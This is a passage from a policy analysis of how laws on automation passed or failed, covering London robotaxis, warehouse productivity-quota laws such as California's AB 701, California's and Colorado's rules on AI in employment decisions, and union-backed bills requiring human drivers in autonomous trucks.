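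Waymo, Uber and Lyft had hoped to start commercial services in London in 2026, as Bambridge (2026) reported in *UK opens door to robotaxis becoming commercial passenger services*. By mid-October, none of London's three prospective operators had formally applied for a permit, according to Wright (2026) in *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on September 3, but under old private hire licences. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that those licences require a driver who is ready to intervene and legally responsible throughout. The 2018 rule applies only to a car that nobody needs to monitor, so it does not cover these rides. Eight years after Parliament passed the rule, it has had almost nothing to apply to, and nobody knows how easily insurers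 will recover money from a manufacturer.

The groups that got least from the Act have become more active since it passed. In July 2026 the App Drivers & Couriers Union asked Andy Burnham, then about to become prime minister, to pause the robotaxi plans, saying they endangered the public and tens of thousands of jobs (Morning Star's *Taxi drivers' union calls on Burnham to halt driverless car trials*). In October the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that the vehicles on trial were not wheelchair accessible, and asked for a fair transition and funding for private hire drivers. Its survey found 42 percent of Londoners opposed to autonomous passenger vehicles and 29 percent in favour.

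The committee also wants the national government to let Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, issue the permits. At present TfL can only give or refuse consent once, and a national agency handles everything after that. Connick (2026), in *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, defended this arrangement on the government's behalf, writing that it followed the Law Commissions' advice and kept safety standards consistent across the country, and that there were no plans to change it. EconoTimes reported in *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026) that the mayor, Sadiq Khan, has been lobbying for more powers and has raised the idea of a cap on vehicle numbers.

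### Why it was easier than in Washington

One party's control of Parliament explains less than an American reader might expect. When the 2018 Act passed, the Conservatives had no majority in the Commons and relied on the votes of a small Northern Irish party. In 2024 they had a Commons majority but not one in the Lords, where the bill began. Labour tried to tighten the bill but not to stop it. But both governments controlled Parliament's timetable. A minister's bill gets debating time almost automatically, no committee chair can shelve it, and it doesn't need a three-fifths vote in either chamber. Most American bills fail at stages that a British government bill does not have to pass.

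Parliament also had no state laws to override. American bills on self-driving vehicles must settle how much power the states keep, which divides manufacturers from nearly everyone else. Britain's nearest equivalent is London's dispute with the national government over permits, which the Act settled in the national government's favour. That dispute became heated only after the bill had passed and the cars were on the streets.

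The Law Commissions' work mattered mostly because it moved the hard arguments out of Parliament. Insurers, carmakers and safety groups debated definitions and duties through three consultations before there was any bill to vote on, and ministers could then defend the result as the advice of a neutral body. Connick was still relying on that advice in 2026. This kind of preparation doesn't guarantee a law, since governments have not acted on other Commission reports. It also works best for questions that lawyers can answer, and it did not settle whether drivers should lose their jobs to the technology. Job losses are now one of the main complaints against the technology.

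Settling liability early probably did the most to keep the coalition together. Parliament decided in 2018 who pays a crash victim, so by 2024 the groups with the most money at stake had no reason to reopen the question. The decision was also easier to make in 2018, when there were no self-driving cars on sale, no victims and no claims to pay. In Washington, by contrast, trial lawyers abandoned the 2018 Senate bill in a fight over injured people's rights to sue.

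The law was easier to pass because Britain already required every motorist to buy insurance, and Parliament only had to widen an existing policy. American companies that use AI face no such general requirement, and some of their insurers have begun to exclude losses that AI causes.

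## Work quotas and automated managers: state laws backed by unions

Unions had little influence on Britain's self-driving law, but they were behind the American warehouse laws. In 2021 California passed the first statute on productivity quotas for warehouse workers, at the request of the Teamsters and their allies, and five more states have copied it. Broader rules covering automated decisions in every industry have fared much worse. California's governor vetoed one such bill before signing its successor, and Colorado repealed its law before it took effect.

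### How software sets and enforces a quota

A worker who packs orders in a large warehouse scans each item, and the company's software logs the item and the time. The software uses this log to calculate the worker's speed and divide the shift into time on task and time off task. The company sets a threshold and can suspend, demote or fire a worker who stays below it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Warehouse distribution centers* (2021), a staff analysis of the California bill, says Amazon deserves credit or blame, "depending on one's viewpoint", for pioneering the method. The bill's findings described tasks timed to the minute or second.

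The workers may not know the threshold. Veronica Kern, who sorted products at Amazon's warehouse in Moreno Valley, said managers showed workers live data on how far they were falling short but often would not name the target. One told her that she was in the bottom 5 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Amazon fined nearly $6 million for violations at Inland Empire warehouses* (2024). Amazon says it has no fixed quotas and judges each person over a long period against the rest of the site. Being compared with coworkers can be harder on a worker than having a fixed quota. If a site disciplines its slowest 5 percent and everyone speeds up by a tenth, the cutoff also rises by a tenth, and just as many people fall below it.

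Breaks count against the worker unless someone overrides the software. The Markup's *California May Be the First State to Legislate Amazon Warehouse Conditions* (2021) describes an Amazon worker named Barrera, who needed her whole ten-minute rest break to walk to the bathroom and back. Two days after a dispute over her time off task, she came to work and found that her badge no longer opened the door because Amazon had fired her. She later organized for the Warehouse Worker Resource Center, a Southern California nonprofit that helped write the California bill.

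### The injury figures

Supporters of the bill argued that the pace of work injures people. Federal statistics for 2018 showed that warehouse workers were hurt almost twice as often as private-sector workers in general. The Athena Coalition, an alliance of groups that campaign against Amazon, used the company's own injury records in a 2019 report and calculated that its injury rate was nearly twice that of the warehouse sector. About three-quarters of the recorded injuries were sprains, strains and torn ligaments. Workers who needed time off were away for an average of five and a half weeks. Journalists at the Center for Investigative Reporting calculated that Amazon's injury rate rose by 33 percent between 2016 and 2019. The committee's staff relied on all three sources.

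The records are fairly good evidence, because Amazon had no reason to exaggerate its injuries, but the comparisons are weaker. The private sector includes office workers, who don't lift boxes all day. Amazon also differs from other warehouse companies in more than its quotas. It ships unusually fast and replaces workers quickly, and new workers in any physical job get hurt more often. The comparisons therefore can't separate the effect of quotas from the other effects of working at Amazon. In a survey by the advocacy group Human Impact Partners, most of the Amazon workers who responded reported worsening fatigue, pain or anxiety since they started, but the survey had no comparison group. The staff also cited a 57 percent rise in deaths among California warehouse workers in 2020, but infection probably explains much more of that rise than quotas do.

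Business groups mostly did not dispute the figures. They argued that employers already pay for injuries through workers' compensation and so have a strong reason to prevent them. The committee's staff replied that if this were enough, Amazon's injury rate should have been falling, and suggested that the company might have judged injuries cheaper than slower delivery. The staff were guessing about Amazon's motives, but compensation does not cover all of an injured worker's losses, so an employer that considers only its own costs will tolerate more injuries than its workers would.

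### How AB 701 passed

A 2020 bill that would have stopped employers from counting bathroom visits and legal breaks against a quota died on the floor of the California Senate. Lorena Gonzalez, the Democratic Assembly member from San Diego who wrote it, introduced AB 701 the next year. Its sponsors were the Teamsters' California lobbying arm, the Los Angeles County Federation of Labor and the Warehouse Worker Resource Center. Dozens of unions, immigrant-rights groups and legal aid organizations supported the bill, as did the California Employment Lawyers Association, whose members represent workers. The California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, which included retailers, grocers, truckers, farmers and manufacturers. The committee staff's lists of supporters and opponents include no insurers or disability groups.

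In May the Chamber put the bill on its annual list of "job killers", a label that frightens moderate Democrats. The California Chamber of Commerce's *AB 701 (Gonzalez) Warehouse Distribution Centers* (2021), a floor alert to Assembly members, objected to new lawsuits, a "never-ending presumption of retaliation" and a duplicate safety regulation. Gonzalez then negotiated. The changes made after the bill reached the Senate went in both directions:

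| Subject | Text of July 7, 2021 | Law as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Strain injuries | Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace safety agency, must propose a warehouse standard by January 2023 | No standard |
| Sites with many injuries | No special rule | If a site's rate is at least 1.5 times the industry average, state agencies notify the labor commissioner, who decides whether to investigate |
| Bathroom use | Not mentioned separately | No quota may prevent it, including a reasonable time to walk there and back |
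| Protection from retaliation | 90 days, renewed by every request for data | 90 days, for the first request in a calendar year |
| Data requests by former workers | No limit | One |
| Lawsuits by workers | Open-ended court orders | Orders limited mainly to suspending the quota and undoing the punishment |

The California Legislature's *AB-701 Warehouse distribution centers* (2021) covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state. They must give each worker a written description of every quota and the punishment for missing it. An employer may not discipline a worker for missing a quota it never disclosed, or one that leaves no time for legal breaks or for following safety rules. Time spent complying with safety rules counts as productive. A worker who believes a quota has broken these rules can demand their own speed data from the last 90 days, which the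 employer must provide within 21 days. If the employer punishes the worker within 90 days of the first request, the law presumes retaliation and the employer has to show another reason.

Dropping the Cal/OSHA standard was the largest loss. The agency would have had to base the standard on work pace, recovery time, repetitive motion and the force of each movement, and to address how quotas affect the risk of injury. It was the only provision that could have led an official to find a pace too fast. Under the law as passed, a quota that allows every break but wears out a worker's shoulder over two years is legal unless it violates an existing safety rule.

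In its August letter, the Chamber gave two reasons for opposing the standard. First, California already had a rule on repetitive-motion injuries, though the Chamber acknowledged that this rule did not cover everything in the bill. Second, the standard would make Cal/OSHA define production quotas for employers, which is what the sponsors wanted. The Chamber's example was farming, where a storm can force growers to move a crop quickly. By September the bill excluded farm-product warehouses, but the July version had not listed them among the covered industries, so the exclusion was a very small concession.

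Sheheryar Kaoosji, director of the Warehouse Worker Resource Center, explained the concession in the Los Angeles Times' *California takes on Amazon* (2021), saying "We gave up a good amount to get moderates to agree". The votes only partly support his account. According to LegiScan's *CA AB701* (2021), the Assembly passed the final text 52 to 19, the same margin as for the stronger version. If the concession won votes, it won them in the Senate, where the 2020 bill had died and AB 701 passed 26 to 11, five votes more than the 21 needed for a majority. The sponsors may have given up more than they needed to, though they could not have known that in August. All six legislators who sponsored the bill were Democrats, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 22, 2021.

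### The Amazon fines

California announced its first large penalty under the law in June 2024. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million* (2024) reports 59,017 violations at two warehouses, in Moreno Valley and Redlands, between October 2023 and March 2024. At $100 per violation, the fine came to $5,901,700. Nearly 3,000 people worked there, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*, so the fine was roughly $2,000 per worker. The Warehouse Worker Resource Center, one of the bill's sponsors, helped with the investigation and reported that penalties under the law since September 2023 totaled $7.8 million. Amazon's fine was about three-quarters of that.

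The violations were failures to give written notice of quotas. Amazon argued that it had no quotas to disclose because it compared workers with their peers. The labor commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, called that peer-to-peer system "exactly the kind of system" the law was meant to prevent. The statute's text gives Amazon an argument, because it defines a quota partly as a "specified productivity speed" and a ranking does not specify a speed in advance. But if Amazon won on that point, any company could avoid the law by ranking its workers. Amazon appealed and, as of June 2024, was waiting for a hearing.

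The fines are evidence that California enforces the notice rule, but not that the law reduces injuries, because a company can comply with that rule while setting a punishing quota. The injury figures that helped pass the bill all predate the law, so they cannot measure its effect either. Researchers could test the effect by comparing injury rates at covered warehouses with those at similar warehouses in states without such a law, before and after the law took effect.

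### Six states and a stalled federal bill

Littler, a law firm that represents employers, asked in 2021 whether California's law would spread to other states in a "California contagion", and later found that it had. Littler's *Warehouse Quota Notice Laws* lists similar laws in New York (in effect from June 2023), Minnesota (July 2023), Washington (May 2024) and Oregon (January 2025). Connecticut became the sixth state with such a law in 2026.

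Three bills failed in Connecticut in 2025, including one proposed by Governor Ned Lamont. In February 2026 Lamont offered a new version, and within weeks legislative leaders had put most of it into a 121-page emergency bill that covered many other subjects. Lamont signed it on March 3. Marc Freedman of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained that this had cut businesses out of the usual process (Freedman 2026). His description is fair, since the same proposal had failed three times by the ordinary route. Railroads used the same tactic in 2015, when they got their extension through a highway bill.

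Connecticut's law applies to employers with 250 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 in the state. The single-site threshold is higher than California's. Employers had until August 1 to hand out notices. The law's definition of a quota is also longer, listing four kinds of standard, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Attention Connecticut Warehouse Employers*. That should leave less room for arguments like Amazon's.

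The Teamsters called the effort to pass Connecticut's warehouse law a "multi-year fight". *Connecticut's Warehouse Mandate Is Getting National Attention for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), from the Yankee Institute, a free-market think tank, pointed out that the union endorsed Governor Lamont for re-election in May. The institute predicted that the law would do its damage gradually, as companies stopped proposing new warehouses. This prediction is hard to check, and the institute did not suggest a way to do so.

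The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill in 2025, but the governor vetoed it. Legislators introduced others in Rhode Island, Massachusetts, Delaware and Georgia. Supporters introduced a federal bill in May 2024 and a Senate version, S. 2613, on July 31, 2025. The Senate version went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions and had not passed out of committee when Littler reviewed it in 2026.

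### California's "No Robo Bosses" bills

In March 2025 Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 7 to extend limits on automated management from warehouses to every industry. The bill would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers, and from using it to punish them for unionizing or to infer their religion or other protected characteristics (Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025)). Employers would also have had to tell workers about the systems they used. The state labor commissioner and public prosecutors could have sought civil penalties.

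Both chambers amended the bill through the spring and summer and passed it in September. Opponents still thought it was too broad. In a *Veto Request* to Newsom, Choi (2025), a Republican state senator, objected that the bill covered businesses of every size, low-risk software, independent contractors, and decisions that a human had helped make, but exempted unions.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. HR Dive quotes his complaint that the bill "imposes unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous ..." and did not directly address misuse. He also thought upcoming rules from the state's privacy agency would cover some of the same issues, though Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) notes that his veto message did not explain which ones. His objection to the notices was the strongest. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes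 No Robo Bosses Act*, a law firm's advice to employers, a company would have had to disclose software that only drew up a basic schedule. Workers who get a notice about every program learn very little from any of them. But McNerney could fix the notice requirements without changing the ban on automated firing.

The successor, SB 947, seems to have done much of that. McNerney introduced it in February 2026 and presented it as an answer to the governor's concerns, according to MLex's *California senator reintroduces No Robo Bosses Act after last year's veto* (2026). The bill kept the central ban and extended it to "deactivation", the term app companies use for cutting off a driver or courier (California Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026)). If software is the main evaluator, a person has to review and corroborate the decision. Notice is tied to that decision. Workers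 have a right to know if AI was used to discipline or fire them and can ask for the data behind it, according to a summary on the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's website. Business groups were not satisfied, and the California Farm Bureau's *Legislature Passes Workplace Technology Restraints, Tech Displacement Notice Bills* (2026) still described SB 947 as regulating "low-risk applications".

The Assembly passed the bill 53 to 14, and the Senate gave final approval 28 to 10. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, less than a year after he vetoed an earlier version. The drafting was not the only thing that had changed. Unions had a slate of nine AI bills that year, and labor leaders had told the governor that the outcome would affect their support for a presidential campaign. Newsom signed seven of the nine and vetoed two on health care (Johnson 2026). The signed bills included bans on AI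 surveillance in workplace bathrooms and on software that claims to read workers' emotions (California Federation of Labor Unions 2026). The federation's president by then was Lorena Gonzalez, who had written AB 701.

The presidential campaign probably influenced Newsom's decision to sign the seven bills more than the narrower notice rule, which could explain his change of course on only one of them. He had vetoed several union-backed AI bills the year before, as well as earlier bills requiring drivers in self-driving trucks and SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the most advanced AI models. Trump had a similar motive when he endorsed the rail crew mandate four months before Newsom signed the bills. In both cases, unions got what they wanted from a politician who needed their voters.

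### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado went further than either California bill. SB 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered software that helps make important decisions about people in employment, housing, health care, education, lending and several other fields. It required companies that built or used such systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment by race, sex, disability and similar traits. Companies had to run risk-management programs, assess each system's impact, notify consumers, and let them correct wrong data and appeal. Only the state attorney general could enforce the law. Businesses still feared that lawyers would exploit its ambiguities to bring private suits, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026).

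The lead sponsor of Colorado's AI act was Robert Rodriguez, the Democratic majority leader in the state senate. The 2024 text treated insurers as fully compliant if they were subject to the state's separate 2021 law on insurers' use of consumer data and algorithms, and it treated banks under comparable federal or state supervision similarly. Employers with fewer than fifty workers were exempt from the risk programs and impact assessments if they did not train the system on their own data. The insurance exemption gave insurers, a well-organized industry, little reason to fight the act. Technology companies and most other large employers got no such exemption.

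Polis signed the act with stated reservations and asked the legislature to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. The legislature could not agree on a revision in its 2025 regular session. In a special session that August, competing bills failed and members settled for delaying the start date to June 30, 2026. Polis appointed a working group in October, and in mid-March it published a proposal that the legislature adopted nearly word for word (Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*).

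xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block Colorado's original AI Act. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, the first time the federal government had tried to invalidate a state AI law, and three days later a magistrate judge granted a joint request to freeze enforcement (LawFuel). The new bill, SB 26-189, passed the House 57 to 6 and the Senate 34 to 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, 2026. The lawsuit helps explain why the bill passed quickly, but not its content, most of which the working group had written more than a month before the Justice Department joined the suit. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) points to wider pressures, including the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the European Union's decision to delay parts of its own AI Act.

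Colorado's replacement for its AI Act drops the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments. It keeps notices, disclosure and record-keeping for systems that "materially influence" a consequential decision. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which can reach $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)).

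At the signing of Colorado's new AI law, state senate president James Coleman recalled applying for a job and hearing nothing, then reapplying two weeks later as James instead of Rashad and getting it (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*). His story fits the old law better. The new law requires a company to tell applicants that software had a part in the decision, but the old law would also have required it to check for that kind of bias before anyone applied.

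### Why the narrow rule spread

The simplest explanation is that a narrow rule gives fewer companies a reason to fight it. Many groups opposed AB 701, but most of their members didn't run large warehouses, and the Chamber dropped its harshest label after legislators changed the lawsuit provisions. SB 7 and the Colorado act covered companies in every industry, and those companies still had a reason to lobby after the first round of amendments.

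The more important difference may be that the quota laws had an organized beneficiary. Amazon is a highly concentrated target, which on Wilson's grid should make a law hard to pass. But in 2021 the Teamsters had just resolved to spend "all resources necessary" on organizing Amazon's workers. The union also represents workers at UPS, which competes with Amazon in delivery and gains if Amazon has to slow down. This is close to Yandle's pairing of a moral cause with an economic interest, and it gave the quota bills a backer that would come back to Connecticut after three defeats. The Colorado act protected job applicants and would-be tenants, who usually never learn that software rejected them. Privacy groups such as EPIC followed the act closely, but they cannot offer a governor a union's members or endorsements.

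The quota laws also required less. Legal breaks and safety rules already existed, and the Chamber said it did not oppose complying with them. AB 701 mostly gave workers a way to find out when a quota broke those rules. Colorado's duty of reasonable care was new, and it was unclear what would satisfy it. The comparison therefore somewhat overstates the advantage of narrow laws. California had removed the most demanding part of AB 701, a Cal/OSHA standard, before any other state copied the law. If that standard had stayed in, the bill might have met as much resistance as Colorado's act did. Both states ended up with laws that mainly require disclosure.

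SB 947 is the main exception to this account. It applies across industries and goes beyond disclosure by requiring a person to review the decision. But it covers a short list of decisions that any worker understands, and the same unions wanted it badly enough to tie it to a presidential campaign. Such leverage has limits. All six states with quota laws had Democratic governors and legislatures when they passed them, and even in Democratic Illinois the governor vetoed a quota bill.

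Timing also hurt Colorado's law. AB 701 took effect a little over three months after Newsom signed it, which left opponents little time to undo it. Colorado's legislators gave companies twenty-one months to prepare, and the companies' lobbyists used that time to get the law postponed and then replaced.

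## Bills requiring a driver in every self-driving truck

The quota laws let employers keep their software as long as they disclosed its targets. But the Teamsters have asked for a trained person in every self-driving truck, which would cancel much of what a company saves by automating it. The legislatures of California and Colorado have each passed this requirement twice. Governors Gavin Newsom and Jared Polis, both Democrats, vetoed it every time, even when almost no legislator had voted against it.

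### California's AB 316 of 2023

In 2012 the California legislature gave the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the power to regulate autonomous vehicles. The department allowed driverless cars from 2018 but excluded anything of 10,001 pounds or more, roughly the point at which a van becomes a truck. After years of industry lobbying, it held a workshop on January 27, 2023, about lifting that exclusion. Cecilia Aguiar-Curry, a Democratic Assembly member, had introduced AB 316 the day before. (An unrelated 2025 law has the same number.)

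According to *AB 316* (2023), a staff analysis by the Assembly Committee on Transportation, the bill would have required a "human safety operator" aboard any heavy autonomous vehicle on a public road, whether it was being tested or carrying freight or passengers. The operator would have had to know how to drive the vehicle and shut its system off, and to hold the license an ordinary driver would need. The bill would initially have changed nothing on the road, because the DMV did not yet allow heavy autonomous vehicles even with a driver. It would have stopped the department from removing the driver without the legislature's consent. As introduced, the requirement had no end date, but the version that passed guaranteed it for only five years.

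The Teamsters sponsored the bill with the California Labor Federation, by then led by AB 701's author, Lorena Gonzalez. Highway-safety advocates, highway patrol officers and a motorcyclists' group supported it. The national association of truckers who own their own rigs also supported it, warning that the technology creates new risks (Land Line's *California Senate advances autonomous trucks restriction*). AVIA, the self-driving industry's trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, arguing that legislators should leave safety standards to the experts at the DMV and the highway patrol.

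The committee's staff saw this as the central question and doubted that the DMV had earned that trust. The agency had never suspended a deployment permit because of how the vehicles drove, even after Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled 80 vehicles following a crash that injured two people.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 22. In the *AB 316 Veto Message* (2023), he called it unnecessary because the DMV already had the authority it needed and was preparing rules. He also told the state's labor agency to recommend ways to soften the effect on jobs. Fortune (2023) reported that his business development office had warned that the bill would push companies out of the state. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom kills driverless truck safety bill, says he trusts the DMV* reported that he had appointed the DMV's director, a Silicon Valley businessman.

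Ten days after the veto, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a hit-and-run driver knocked the person into its path. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit amid claims that the company had paused its crash video before the dragging began. Both sides could cite the case, since the DMV did eventually act but had depended on Cruise for its evidence.

### The second and third attempts

The 2024 bill, AB 2286, was nearly identical. It required the DMV to report on the technology's effects on safety and employment and to recommend whether to keep requiring a driver. Farrah of AVIA said more than fifty organizations, including disability advocates, opposed it (Transport Topics' *California Passes Similar AV Legislation Vetoed Last Year*).

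Newsom (2024) gave a different reason this time, writing in *AB 2286 Veto Message* that 35 jurisdictions had authorized tests of heavy autonomous vehicles and California was the only state that actively prohibited them. He added that his office had offered several rounds of amendments, which "were unfortunately not accepted". He did not describe them, so it is hard to judge whether the unions turned down a reasonable compromise. He also vetoed a companion bill, AB 3061, which would have made companies report collisions and traffic violations.

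In 2025, Aguiar-Curry targeted deliveries instead. AB 33 would have barred driverless vehicles from delivering goods to homes, or to businesses that would use or sell the goods, with a fine of $10,000 for a first violation and $25,000 after that. Driverless trucks could still have hauled freight between warehouses. But the bill also covered small delivery vehicles that were already legal, so it threatened existing businesses. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 33* (2025) lists the state's trial lawyers among the supporters, along with the unions and San Francisco's Board of Supervisors. The National Federation of the Blind of California joined the industry in opposition. No insurer appears on either list. A senator moved the bill to the inactive file in September 2025, and it was still there the following July.

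| Bill | Who would have needed a driver | Floor votes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 (2023) | Autonomous vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more | Assembly 69–4, Senate 36–2 | Vetoed September 22, 2023 |
| California AB 2286 (2024) | The same vehicles | Assembly 70–1; also passed the Senate | Vetoed September 27, 2024 |
| California AB 33 (2025) | Autonomous vehicles delivering goods to homes and businesses | Assembly 57–7 | Shelved in the Senate |
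| Colorado HB26-1286 (2026) | Autonomous trucks of 26,001 pounds or more | House 59–4, Senate 27–8 | Vetoed May 28, 2026 |

### Colorado and the other states

Colorado's HB26-1286, sponsored by two Democrats and two Republicans, was the second such bill to reach Polis. It would have required a person with a commercial license in the cab, but that person would have had to sit in the driver's seat only when the truck carried hazardous materials. The requirement would have expired on September 1, 2031, and the chief of the state patrol would have had to report by November 2030 on how it had affected safety and whether to continue it. Despite these limits, Polis objected that the bill "risks preventing Coloradans from being on the cutting edge of innovation" (Jenkins (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*).

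The governor vetoed this bill, so Colorado has no such law. The summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026) can be misleading because it refers to "the act" and is described as applying to the bill "as enacted", but the same page records the veto.

Similar bills failed in Delaware, Indiana, Maryland and Texas in 2025. In 2026 the Alaska House passed one unanimously, but it stalled in the Senate. Narrower bills in Alabama and Iowa also failed that year. Alabama's would have banned autonomous oversized loads, and Iowa's would have required a driver only for hazardous shipments.

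No state appears to have a permanent law that specifically requires a driver in heavy self-driving trucks. Kentucky came closest in 2024, when its legislature overrode Governor Andy Beshear's veto of a bill that opened the state's roads to driverless vehicles but temporarily required a driver in the heaviest trucks. Legislators included the driver rule as a concession to get the industry bill passed, whereas the Teamsters have sought such a rule as a separate law.

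### What passed instead

Newsom did sign AB 1777 in 2024, after San Francisco's emergency services complained about robotaxis blocking their crews. The law requires companies to run an emergency phone line and let officials order their vehicles out of an area. Police, who had no driver to ticket, can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer for a traffic violation. The officer leaves the notice in the vehicle, and the company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) points out that the law sets no penalty for a notice and does not require police to send the DMV a copy, so the department has no sure way of learning that a company withheld one.

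On April 28, 2026, the DMV opened California to heavy driverless trucks. A developer must first test for 500,000 miles with a driver and then 500,000 without one, including at least 100,000 miles in California in each phase. It must also prepare a safety case. Trucks may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads or household goods. The 2024 draft that Newsom cited in his second veto would have limited them to roads with speed limits of 50 miles per hour or more. The final rules bar them only from local roads with limits of 25 miles per hour or less, with exceptions for direct routes between freight facilities. But the DMV can now restrict a company's fleet, hours or territory, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke a permit.

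Unions got part of what they wanted in SB 1246, which became law on September 30, 2026. From July 2028, anyone driving a vehicle remotely must be in the United States and hold a license valid in California, and companies must send technicians to crashes and stalled vehicles (CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026)). City attorneys can sue for penalties. The law creates jobs on the ground but doesn't require a driver in the cab. Senator Dave Cortese, who wrote the bill, originally promised emergency crews an on-site contact within ten minutes (Office of Senator Cortese's *No Driver, No Oversight?*), but the enacted version leaves response times to DMV guidelines.

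### The Teamsters' lawsuit

Teamsters California sued the DMV over its rules for autonomous trucks on August 5, 2026, in Alameda County Superior Court. California agencies must prepare a full economic assessment of any rule that would have an impact of $50 million or more in its first year. The DMV estimated that its rules would cost $5.8 million and did not prepare one. The union estimates almost $288 million in direct costs, and almost $576 million when indirect costs are included (Riquelmy, in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*). Much of that is money truck developers would spend on buildings, vehicles and staff in California, so to win on this point the union has to argue that the rules will attract a lot of investment.

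The union wants the court to throw out the rules. *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026), from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, concedes that the procedural complaint may have merit but objects that the union asked for a repeal instead of the missing study. But the complaint also asks the judge to classify the rules as major, which would require the study.

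Days after the union sued, the DMV gave Aurora and Kodiak the first permits to test self-driving heavy trucks (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Gatik also has one. These permits require a safety driver. Around the start of September, the case was still pending and permit applications were moving ahead, according to FreightWaves' *Teamsters suit tests California's driverless truck rules*.

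### Whether a driver in the cab prevents crashes

Driverless trucks have not driven far enough for anyone to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. In 2020 there were 1.34 deaths on American roads for every 100 million miles driven by all vehicles. At that rate, human drivers would average about one death every 75 million miles, and California requires one million test miles. That is enough to show that a truck often stalls or brakes for no reason, but not whether it is more or less likely than a person to kill someone. Waymo's good record with robotaxis does not answer the question for trucks, because an 80,000-pound truck needs far more room to stop.

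The industry argues that software avoids human mistakes. Federal figures for 2020, which the committee's staff cited in 2023, suggest that this benefit is limited. Investigators recorded a driver-related factor, such as speeding, for 32 percent of the truck drivers in fatal crashes. For 63 percent of the trucks, the critical event was a vehicle, person or object in the truck's lane or moving into it. Faster braking might prevent some of those crashes, but a truck with a driver can also have automatic emergency braking, which cut crashes by about half in a federal study the staff cited.

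The better union argument is that a driver could move a truck after its automated system fails. During a power outage in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and a dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold. A tractor-trailer stopped in a freeway lane would be much more dangerous. The DMV addresses this by requiring that trucks come to a controlled stop after a system failure and that companies answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, but a truck would still stay where it stopped until someone retrieved it.

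A person in the seat does not reliably prevent crashes. Staff cited the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as a reason for caution about autonomous vehicles, but that test car had a safety driver who did not brake in time. People monitor a machine badly when it almost never needs them. The evidence supports requiring a driver during testing, when failures are frequent and takeovers provide data, but it is much weaker for requiring one in every truck indefinitely. The proposed expiry dates partly allowed for this. However, a state that requires a driver in every truck produces no crash record for trucks without one, so its officials would have to rely on data from places like Texas when the review came due.

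### What would happen to drivers' jobs

The DMV said its rules were unlikely to eliminate any California jobs, while the Teamsters say they could eventually eliminate more than 200,000. Both are forecasts, and driverless freight is still too small to have measurably affected employment.

The forecasts that the bills' opponents rely on include job losses. A 2022 study from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed AB 316, estimated that autonomous trucking would create 2,400 jobs in California but put about 461,000 long-distance drivers at risk if every long-haul fleet adopted it. The second figure must be national, since it is more than twice the Teamsters' count of all truck drivers in California. The study predicted that layoffs would come slowly and that drivers would move to shorter routes. Other research that the staff cited casts doubt on the move to shorter routes, because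 40 percent of the long-haul drivers interviewed lived in rural areas, far from most short-haul work. Labor is roughly 40 percent of the cost of trucking. A 2026 University of Illinois study estimated that driverless trucks could cut transportation costs by 35 percent, and it is hard to see how trucking companies could save that much while employing as many drivers.

Companies reply that they cannot fill the jobs they have. William Hall, who owns a trucking firm at the Port of Oakland, told ABC7 that finding and keeping drivers is usually a company's biggest problem (*California approves testing of driverless semi-trucks despite union pushback*, 2026). Turnover in long-haul trucking has run at nearly 100 percent a year, which could let companies cut driver jobs without many layoffs. But the committee's staff blamed the turnover on efforts to cut drivers' pay, so it doesn't prove that nobody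 wants the work.

The DMV's estimate is reasonable for the first year or two, when every truck in the program has a driver aboard, but it is of little use for predicting the following decade. The jobs claim is the stronger half of the Teamsters' case, but it would justify wage replacement or retraining at least as well as a rule requiring a driver.

### Why large majorities were not enough

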